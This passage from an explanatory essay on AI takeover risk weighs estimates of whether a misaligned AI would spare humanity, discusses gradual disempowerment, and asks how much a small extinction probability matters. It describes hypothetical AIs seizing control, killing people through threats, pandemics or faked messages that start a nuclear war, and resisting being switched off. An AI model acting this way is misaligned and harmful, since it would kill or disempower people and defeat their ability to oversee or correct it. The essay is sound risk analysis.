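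Another objection is that if tiny motives matter, tiny harmful motives matter too. An AI might slightly prefer to turn the Earth into something more beautiful or productive that had no room for people. Greenblatt answers that it could do so and still keep people alive elsewhere using few extra resources.

#### Impatience, competition and neglect

Greenblatt thinks there are three main ways an AI could have a small motive to spare people and still let most of them die.

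The AI might be impatient. If it valued resources 10% less for every year it had to wait, a month's delay would make it lose almost 0.9% of the value it hoped to gain, nearly nine million times the billionth that a patient AI might lose. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make takeover less likely, since the AI would gain less from a distant future and have more reason to accept a deal with people now.

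Several AIs might instead be competing. A week's delay barely matters to AIs as a group, but one AI could lose its share if the others used the week to claim more. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could all agree to slow down, as countries sometimes agree to limit weapons, but they might not trust one another, or their agreement might leave people out.

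Finally, the AI might be willing to keep people alive but never get round to it. Companies and governments rarely pursue goals that are very cheap, very minor and unrelated to their other work, even if their members would approve. Greenblatt thinks an AI managing a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

### Trade with distant or hypothetical parties

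An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. The simplest case is ordinary trade. If the AI expected to meet aliens one day, it might keep some humans, or records of their brains, in case the aliens wanted to buy them, though a buyer might not appear for a billion years. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store brain records for this purpose, but he thinks most versions of this would involve something people would call death.

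Greenblatt also considers "acausal trade", in which the parties never communicate. Suppose two people in separate locked rooms can each do the other a small favour, and both know that they think in exactly the same way. If one decides to do the favour, she has good reason to believe that the other has decided the same, so she can expect to benefit. An AI might similarly believe that powerful beings exist in parts of the universe it can never reach, and that some of them care about species like ours. If it spares humans, it can expect that beings who reason in a similar way are doing things it values where they live.

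Another version uses simulations. A civilisation that kept control of its AI could create simulated worlds in which an AI wrongly believes it has taken over, and reward it if it spares the people there. A real AI that had taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these tests. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the idea goes back at least to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later discussed it as "anthropic capture".

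The reward could be large enough to matter even if the AI thought a test very unlikely. Suppose the AI would give up a billionth of a universe by sparing people, but would gain a hundredth of one by passing the test. If the chance of a test is one in a million, the expected reward is a hundred-millionth of a universe, ten times what the AI would give up. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected reward is only a hundred-thousandth of what it would give up. Nobody knows how an advanced AI would estimate this chance, or whether it would care about such a reward.

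Some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply that other versions of history exist, including some in which people succeed in aligning AI. Those people might offer the AIs in our history something in exchange for keeping us alive. Christiano thinks people who kept control would be willing to give up much more than a billionth of a universe to save themselves in other circumstances. But they would have many other uses for their resources, and if nearly all versions of humanity lost control, the few that didn't would have little to offer the AIs that defeated the rest.

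Soares argues against relying on this kind of decision theory in a separate essay, and says that one of the main arguments for it has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. Others object that some beings might offer trades to keep humans alive, others to keep them frozen, and others to have no humans at all. One commenter compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward could be infinite. The wager becomes much less persuasive if there are many possible gods with conflicting demands.

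Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people consider as bad as death. But trade accounts for roughly 60% of his hope that the AI would be slightly motivated to keep people alive, and the AI's own concern for them accounts for the other 40%. Most of his case for survival therefore depends on beings that nobody has observed and on an AI that takes them seriously. The AI would also have to think about all this before it killed everyone, though Greenblatt expects it to have enough computing power to think it through in time.

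### Deaths during the takeover

An AI that was willing to spare people after it had won might still kill many of them to win. Its reasons for sparing them might be strong enough to justify a month's delay but not a 5% higher chance of defeat.

A weaker AI could be more likely to kill people. An AI vastly more capable than humanity might disarm everyone without much violence, while one only slightly ahead would still be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems. Christiano suggests that the weaker AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it had no other reliable way to make them harmless. Even after taking control of most of the world, it might kill more people to protect its position.

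Failed takeover attempts could also cause many deaths. If many AIs went rogue at different times, at least one might benefit from a pandemic, even if most had no reason to start one. That AI might kill a billion people and still fail to take over, and another AI might succeed later. Greenblatt counts such deaths in his estimate and notes that safety measures could reduce them even without preventing an eventual takeover.

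Greenblatt finds it somewhat reassuring that coups by humans usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several commenters reply that coup leaders want people to rule and tax, which an AI with robots would not need. Greenblatt responds that governments of countries that live mainly on mineral wealth also need very few of their citizens, yet coup leaders there don't usually kill everyone else. One commenter answers that such leaders have to sell their minerals abroad and could face sanctions after a massacre. An AI that took over the whole world would not depend on foreign buyers.

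Killing people could also make a takeover harder. A mass attack would alert everyone who survived it, and an AI might need human allies for a time. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could gain control, the AIs build up their power gradually. Greenblatt thinks killing large numbers of people earlier would only have increased their risk of failure. He also asks whether killing 90% of people would give an AI a much better chance than killing 30%. If the first 30% included the people who ran armies and data centres, killing another 60% might improve its chances only slightly.

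Another commenter worries that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking messages between officials and then rebuild with a few surviving robots while governments were in ruins. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. But if the more pessimistic famine estimates are right, taking over this way would kill more than half of humanity before the AI's attitude to survivors mattered.

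### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt combines these possibilities in a rough calculation. He warns that his essay is "low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject, so the numbers are useful mainly for seeing which assumptions matter.

He starts with industrial expansion and estimates an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

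Some adjustments make the result slightly more hopeful. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would be willing to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on people, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. This lowers the chance that their motive to keep people alive is too weak from 20% to about 15%. The AIs might also have no interest in rapid expansion. After these adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

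Greenblatt then adds a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Training might give an AI strange desires about people because they feature so heavily in it. For example, an AI might want to rewire everyone's brain so that they approved of it. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably prefer something less specific than putting living humans in a certain state.

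If expansion doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt gives the takeover itself a 5% chance of doing so and expects it to kill about 25% of people on average. If the three causes are independent, humanity has a 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 78% chance of escaping all of them. The chance of extinction is then 22%, which Greenblatt gives as about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected death toll is therefore 25% + (0.75 × 35%) = 51%, or about half of humanity.

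His estimates have changed several times. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that nobody would survive in those cases. That implied a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50% estimate to 20%.

After publishing his essay, he became a little less optimistic again, raising his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%. He put the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25%, but doesn't make clear whether this last figure covers all causes or only expansion. If it covers only expansion, his other assumptions would bring the total for all causes to about 32%.

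### If slight concern is unlikely

The 85% chance of a small motive matters more than any other number in the calculation. The reader who commented on Redwood Research's site accepted the basic argument but put the chance at no more than 10–15%. He gave about 1% to concern acquired by the AI in training, 1% to trade with humans in other versions of history, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. He thought trade with aliens would work only if enough of them regretted the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it.

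With his figures, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10% (between 0.10 × 0.8 = 8% and 0.15 × 0.8 = 12%).

The chance of extinction depends on what happens when the AIs' motive to spare people is missing or too weak. Greenblatt thinks that AIs with no such motive would end up killing everyone, and his figures fit the assumption that a weak motive would save at least a few people. If *m* is the chance that the AIs have some such motive, the chance of extinction is 1 − (*m* × 0.96 × 0.95). With *m* at 85%, this gives 22%, as before.

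| Chance of a small motive | Chance that it exists and is sufficient | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 22% |
| 60% | 48% | 45% |
| 15% | 12% | 86% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% |

Changing this one assumption is therefore enough to bring Greenblatt's estimate close to the view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 5*, which introduces the supplements on AI's goals, gives the book's two central points on the subject as that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount" and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Greenblatt could largely accept the second point.

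Greenblatt's later comments are a reason to take the 60% row seriously too. He put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves at 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough reason at 75%, but the second estimate applied only if they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those conditions were certain to hold and the two motives were independent, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 84%, almost the same as his original figure. If the conditions were only 50% likely to hold, it would be 59%.

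Even 59% may be too high, because the motives are probably not independent. Greenblatt agrees that if people would not help a powerless species after careful thought, AIs and aliens would be less likely to help one. Another commenter put the chance that trade would lead an AI to keep people alive at no more than 50%, and the chance that its own kindness would at no more than about 25%, but personally favoured much lower numbers. Those upper limits would give a combined chance of 63% if the two motives were independent.

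There is currently no good way to choose between 10% and 85%. Tests can show that a model behaves kindly towards people, but not whether it would make a small sacrifice to keep them alive once it no longer needed anything from them. Soares, who is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt, wrote in an exchange with Christiano that he had not really tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

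### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt's 50% is an average over possible death tolls, not a prediction that a takeover would kill exactly half of humanity. One reader of his essay thinks intermediate death tolls are especially unlikely, and puts the average at about 89%.

This reader expects people to fight back if an AI's expansion threatens to make the Earth uninhabitable. They might defeat it early, with relatively few deaths. If they failed, the AI would have a reason to exterminate them, and the armies, hospitals and power grids that had protected them would no longer work. He compares this to airliner accidents. By his account, about half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like a third or a half of the passengers.

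He also doubts that a rogue AI would be as careful as Greenblatt imagines in calculating what it would lose by sparing people. He says that current systems often seem confused or adopt a malicious persona when they defy their users. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if this damaged its own interests.

His overall forecast is a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He seems to get 89% by counting the first two outcomes as takeovers. If the second outcome kills half of humanity on average, the expected share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%.

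That calculation leaves out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If these takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last group, the expected death toll would fall from 89% to 33 ÷ 47 = 70%. The 89% also isn't a probability of extinction, because the 29% includes futures in which a few people survive.

His argument about air crashes is plausible for a sudden attack by a much stronger AI. It is less convincing for a long struggle between several AIs and governments, because such a struggle could stop at many points. The European conquest of the Americas, for example, brought epidemics that killed most of the indigenous population but left many survivors.

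## Whether survival without control is a moderate outcome

Even the more pessimistic estimates of deaths after an AI takeover leave some chance that people survive, but the survivors might never again have a real say in what happens to them. Such permanent disempowerment would be a moderate harm in the sense that humanity wouldn't be extinct, but it doesn't fit the usual moderate-harm view that AI's damage will be limited or temporary.

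People can let AI make decisions without being disempowered, just as they routinely hand decisions to others while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that ability.

### What life might be like

In the mildest case, people live comfortably while AI systems run everything important. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) considers highly capable AIs with good characters. Such AIs might let people flourish, though perhaps only in areas suited to human abilities, but whether people kept flourishing "would not be entirely up to us".

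Comfortable futures could differ a lot in how much control people kept. AIs might take the rest of the universe and leave people to run the Earth. Humanity would lose access to billions of galaxies, but people would still hold elections, argue about religion and raise their children as they chose. Or AIs might shape human culture to suit their own tastes, so that people were well fed but had little influence even over their own societies.

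An AI might also keep only a small population, in something like a nature reserve. A reserve of 10,000 people would count as survival in most forecasting studies, although 99.9999% of today's population would be gone.

Under permanent neglect, AIs would have no particular wish to hurt people but would take most of the land, water and energy for other purposes. People might live for centuries on what was left, with no way to stop a new factory from poisoning their fields.

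Some outcomes could be worse than death. Humans keep billions of chickens alive because they are useful, many of them in misery. An AI that had a use for living people but no concern for how they felt might treat them similarly. This seems unlikely, since an AI with good machines would have little use for people. But anyone who judged outcomes only by the number of survivors would have to prefer such a future to extinction.

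### How people could lose control without violence

People could also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. People have influence through voting and choosing what to buy, but also because they are needed to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI can do all this better and more cheaply, people will no longer be needed for it and may lose much of their influence.

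A company that keeps human workers when AI is cheaper will lose business to companies that don't. Competition also discourages leaving decisions to people, since an investment fund that waits for a person to approve each trade will be slower than one that doesn't. As wages fall, people's spending has less effect on what companies produce, and more of the economy may go to supplying machines.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but have little influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 2%. People would be twice as rich on average, but whether they stayed rich would depend on whoever, or whatever, controlled the other 98%.

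Governments need people's taxes, their work as officials and soldiers, and at least some of their consent. A government that is funded by taxing AI companies, and uses AI for administration and policing, needs much less from its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to "rentier states" such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are funded mainly by oil revenue and so have less reason to look after their people. The paper claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Gulf states are better examples of relative disempowerment, because many of their citizens live well but have little say in government.

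Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that made their followers poor or killed them usually spread less well, because fewer people were left to pass them on. If AI systems write most of the news, songs and stories and keep people company, an idea could spread widely even if it badly harmed the people who believed it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is that social media algorithms have already made politics more radical and changed election results, but researchers disagree about how large these effects are.

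Keeping a person involved in each decision might not help much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, points out that relying on an AI's advice, though not harmful in itself, becomes disempowering when people come to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Teams of people and AIs with these problems may still take over more and more of the important work if they work faster than people alone.

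The three processes can also reinforce one another. A government could try to protect human jobs, for example, but AI companies would have more and more money to lobby against this and to persuade the public that it was a mistake.

### Criticisms and replies

The researcher Tom Davidson gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He agrees that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own companies, land and other capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. If AIs are paid, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, since it is easy to make more AIs, and governments can tax anything above that. Davidson therefore expects wealth to end up with a small number of people, but not to leave human hands altogether.

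Kulveit replies in the comments that property rights exist only because states enforce them, so people would depend on the state even more than they do now. Unlike a worker who loses their savings, a pensioner who loses their pension can't fall back on wages and may starve. People might also be worse investors than AIs. If AIs started with 1% of all wealth and earned 10% a year while people earned 5%, the AIs would own about half of all wealth after a century. Davidson answers that people could have AIs invest for them, which would close the gap as long as those AIs were loyal.

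Owning something doesn't always mean controlling it. Kulveit gives the example of the British tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name. The present King has almost no say in how officials raise and spend this money, though medieval kings had a lot. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with these examples in mind. If AI gained power in the same way, the process would look more like an ordinary takeover.

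On culture, Davidson argues that people with money would still decide what sells, and that others would copy those who were visibly flourishing. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what people want. One commenter takes a middle position, arguing that French aristocrats read Voltaire because he was far wittier than the writers who defended them, but that AI could make good writing plentiful. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of what AI produced, the commenter suggests, they might make their share about as entertaining as everything else.

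Davidson's strongest point is that a few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If their AIs were loyal and truthful, the AIs would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that AI is ten times less likely to disempower everyone after researchers solve alignment than it is to cause extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe through misalignment.

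Kulveit doubts that these leaders are really in charge even now, because large institutions often control the people who nominally run them. An AI working for a government might serve the institution and leave its officials to approve whatever the AI decided. One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. If some did, their rivals would have to make similar deals to keep up.

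Davidson also tries to construct the most convincing version of the argument himself. In his story, companies and countries use AIs that give their owners a tiny benefit and spend more than 99% of the resources on the AIs' own aims, and people gradually adopt beliefs that make this seem harmless. He finds the story more persuasive than he expected but still thinks it is unlikely. For most people, though, it may not matter much whether a few dozen humans or none stay in charge, since they would lose their influence either way.

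Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so they may organise against AI long before it replaces them. Progress could then slow, reverse or lead to serious conflict.

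This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But some of the best tools of resistance work only while people are needed. A strike hurts an employer who has no other workers, and a general can't stage a coup if the soldiers refuse to march. Early resistance may succeed for the same reasons that Kulveit and colleagues expect later resistance to fail.

### Whether living well would be enough

Some people think a peaceful loss of control could be acceptable or even good. In a comment on Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost much of its power during the Industrial Revolution. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Humans might likewise live well on their investments, as many retired people do, while AIs pursued their own goals. Barnett adds that AIs may deserve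 moral consideration.

Barnett expects the law to protect people. He argues that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it. Another participant, Ian Turner, asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. Barnett's comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the people who enforce today's laws rely on them too, while AIs would not need a law that protected only humans.

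Davidson goes further and says it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AIs that truly shared human interests, because people are often selfish and incompetent. This argument doesn't apply to a takeover by misaligned AIs, which would not share those interests.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some futures in which humanity survives are comparable in seriousness to extinction. In one of them, "flawed realization", civilisation develops extremely advanced technology, but in a way that is dismally flawed and can't be fixed. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise counts "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form" among such futures. He allows that most of the inhabitants might want such a world, so their contentment wouldn't show that it was good.

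Neither definition makes every loss of human control a catastrophe. By "humanity", Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, which need not be our species. A flourishing civilisation of AIs might therefore fulfil humanity's potential in his sense, even if people had no power in it. In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly everyone as an existential catastrophe, but concedes that it would be much less bad if the AIs created something good. Barnett and Bostrom could accept the same definition and still disagree because one of them expects more good to come from such AIs.

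People also disagree about how much self-government is worth. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that losing the power to direct one's own life is itself an existential harm, even if that life is pleasant. If happiness were all that mattered, there would be no reason to free a contented slave. Someone who values self-government mainly as protection against bad rulers will be less worried about a kind AI, but would still have to be sure it would stay kind.

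For someone who cares mostly about people alive today, the difference between comfortable dependence and extinction is enormous, because extinction would mean the deaths of about 8 billion people.

The difference between survival without control and extinction almost disappears for someone who cares mostly about the long-term future. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life. If a billion people lived on Earth for another billion years, that would be 10¹⁸ years of life, or one part in 10¹⁶ of that total. By this count, an AI that kept everyone on Earth perfectly happy but wasted the rest of the universe would destroy nearly as much value as one that killed everyone.

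Many people will find that conclusion absurd, but they can reject Bostrom's arithmetic and still think permanent disempowerment is terrible, because it would also deprive billions of living people, and their children, of any say over their societies. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) objects to defining existential risk by such vast amounts of lost value, because the definition relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. Bostrom himself says his calculation follows from a simplified version of one class of moral theories.

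### Disempowerment compared with extinction

Some people who think AI probably won't cause human extinction still expect it to take control. One commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated a 90% chance of disempowerment and a 30% chance of extinction if AGI arrived within the next few years. If the 90% includes every future in which everyone dies, that leaves a 60% chance that people would survive without control.

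The commenter thought that a civilisation of AIs would probably decide against killing everyone after considering the matter. Most of the 30% chance of extinction came from people misusing AI, or from rogue AIs that acted too early and might later regret it. On these figures, a third of disempowerments would end in extinction, close to Greenblatt's 25% for a takeover. This is only one person's guess, but it shows that someone can put the chance of survival at 70% and still be extremely pessimistic.

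David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100 in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, and thinks it could happen even if AIs faithfully follow their operators' goals. His figure is not an estimate of how many people would die. The AI Impacts surveys can't show whether most researchers agree, because their main question combines extinction with disempowerment.

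### Whether people could regain control

Davidson thinks a gradual loss of control would be easier to correct than a sudden one. People would understand the problem better as it developed and could use powerful AI to help solve it. If the AIs weren't seeking power, he finds it hard to see why people could never coordinate to take control back. An AI that simply does its job may let people switch it off, while one that has seized power will probably resist.

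However, switching it off could do great harm in a country where people had forgotten how to run the power grid without AI. Neighbouring countries that kept their AIs would grow richer and better armed. A government might therefore wait for other countries to act too, and those countries might be waiting for the same reason.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI-generated income, requiring human oversight of important decisions and strengthening democratic institutions. They admit that countries and companies would be tempted to avoid these measures, which would require giving up some of the benefits of AI. They also say nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process. The token tax proposal calls for governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

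To reverse disempowerment, people would first have to notice what they had lost and agree that they wanted it back, which could be difficult if AIs produced most of what they read. They would also need some power, such as votes that still counted, soldiers who would obey them, or AIs that were loyal to them. Finally, they would have to run essential services, or at least survive without them, during the change. People in a rich country in the early stages of gradual disempowerment might meet all of these conditions, while people whom an AI kept in a reserve would probably meet none.

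People who had lost all power could still hope that the AIs would return it voluntarily. Some Indigenous peoples have regained land through the courts of the countries that took it, but only because those countries eventually allowed it. In his report, Carlsmith asks whether a good future is still "open" if future AI systems could choose it but almost certainly won't. He compares this to his own option of jumping out of a window, which is open to him in the same sense.

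## How much weight a small chance of extinction deserves

If someone accepts the arguments for containment, survival and recovery and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1%, a critic may still say they underrate the danger. The critic may mean that 1% is a lot when 8.2 billion lives are at stake, or that the loss from extinction would go far beyond those lives. The critic may also think the true figure is higher, because the reasoning behind the 1% could be wrong.

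### Expected deaths

An event's expected death toll is the number of people it would kill multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity comes to 82 million expected deaths (10% × 820 million), and so does a 1% chance of losing everyone (1% × 8.2 billion). A person who believes in both risks, as separate events, should therefore count extinction as half of the problem even though it is a tenth as likely.

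Even a very low probability of extinction means a large number of expected deaths. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% works out to about 31 million, nearly twice the lowest estimate of the death toll from the 1918 influenza pandemic.

An expected death toll is an average, and with a 1% risk, the most likely outcome by far is that nobody dies. Some people think the average is the right guide, while others would give extra weight to the worst case, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fires. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that under both views, a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss.

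### Parfit's comparison

Counting deaths leaves out everyone who might have lived later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the step from peace to 99% would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the step from 99% to 100% would kill another 82 million. Parfit expects most people to think the first step is the greater loss, but he thinks the second is "very much greater".

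His reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If humanity's possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second. A war that killed 99% of people would destroy much of what exists now, but a war that killed everyone would also prevent the rest of that history.

Parfit says two very different groups could agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total happiness, and extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness that might ever exist. Others care little about total happiness but value science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they can expect that the greatest achievements are still to come.

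In the same book, Parfit explains a problem with the utilitarian version. If only total happiness matters, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members live very well. He calls this the "Repugnant Conclusion" and admits that he hasn't found a theory that avoids both it and the other problems he identifies. The version based on science and justice avoids this problem because it doesn't require adding up happiness.

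Another objection is that nobody is worse off for never having been born. According to the view philosophers call neutrality, creating happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. Extinction would still be terrible for the 8.2 billion people who died, but the second of Parfit's steps would be much smaller than the first. Antinatalists go further. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes them as holding that a choice that leads to extinction is obligatory and a choice that leads to survival is wrong, even if the future people would have been happy and harmed no one.

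Most people seem to disagree with Parfit, as he expected. The British Psychological Society describes a study that gave 1,251 members of the British public one of several versions of his comparison. In the first version, one catastrophe killed 80% of humanity and another killed everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but less than a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from no deaths to 80%. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it can't settle how much the lives of future people matter.

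Parfit's conclusion also depends on what the survivors do. Thorstad assumes in the blog post *High Risk, Low Reward* that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt" after a war that killed 99% of people. Suppose the survivors have a chance *r* of rebuilding, and that only the long-term future counts. Killing the first 99% then destroys a share 1 − *r* of the future's expected value, and killing the last 1% destroys the remaining *r*, so the second loss is greater only if *r* is more than 50%. An optimist about recovery therefore has more reason than a pessimist to treat the last 1% of deaths as special. If AI had taken over and would never let the survivors govern themselves, most of what Parfit's two groups value might be lost before the last person died.

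### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues give a different reason to take low estimates less literally. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening has really calculated its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

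P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't. In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The reader's overall estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

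The same rule can be applied to AI. Suppose an argument that people are too widely dispersed for AI to kill them all implies a 0.1% chance of extinction. A reader trusts the argument at 90%, and thinks the chance of extinction would be 10% if it failed. Then

P(extinction) = (0.1% × 90%) + (10% × 10%) = 0.09% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

The estimate rises elevenfold, and more than nine-tenths of the result comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

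#### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collect evidence that serious errors are common. One analysis suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose.

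An estimate can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right, because the model or theory behind it may be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. An analysis of how AI might kill people could similarly leave out an important mechanism or be overturned by later discoveries.

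But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists argued that it couldn't destroy the Earth because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without doing so. Five years after it opened, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroy planets, anyone alive to ask the question would be on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year.

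#### The number that matters most

The correction therefore depends heavily on how likely extinction would be if the reassuring argument failed. The table varies this probability and keeps the other numbers from the AI example.

| Chance of extinction if the argument fails | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 5.09% |

Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely anyway could reasonably choose the first row, and the correction would hardly matter. Ord and colleagues concede that this probability is usually the hardest to estimate.

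The correction can also count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who says 0.38% may already have allowed for the chance of being wrong, in which case the formula shouldn't raise the number again. The formula applies to the probability a particular argument implies before anyone has allowed for mistakes in it.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. Suppose dispersal and recovery each support an estimate that extinction is only 0.1% likely, and each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, both arguments fail only 1% of the time. If extinction is 10% likely when both fail, the overall estimate is (0.1% × 99%) + (10% × 1%) ≈ 0.2%. Physicists used three arguments about black holes this way in a study of the Large Hadron Collider, where each argument mattered only if the earlier ones failed. The arguments for surviving AI are less independent,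 because an AI that stayed in power could defeat both dispersal and recovery.

#### Why the correction mostly raises low estimates

A risk estimate of 0.1% can be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points, because a probability can't go below zero, but it can be too low by almost 100. If the argument behind the estimate fails, nearly any estimate that replaces it will be higher.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the chance that the argument is wrong matters far more than the number.

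For very high estimates the effect is reversed. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that gives extinction a 95% chance if it is sound. Someone who trusts the argument at 50%, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should conclude

P(extinction) = (95% × 50%) + (5% × 50%) = 47.5% + 2.5% = 50%

Accepting that they may be wrong therefore raises optimists' estimates and lowers pessimists', but the optimist's 1.1% and the pessimist's 50% still differ by a factor of about 45. The pessimist also moves further in absolute terms, by 45 percentage points compared with the optimist's one.

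Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might be wrong. But they say that even someone who is 90% sure it is wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million, because the 10% chance that it is right accounts for almost all of the new estimate.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Critics worry that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. However unlikely he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward big enough to make the expected gain exceed the loss. Similarly, anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could demand any sacrifice to prevent it.

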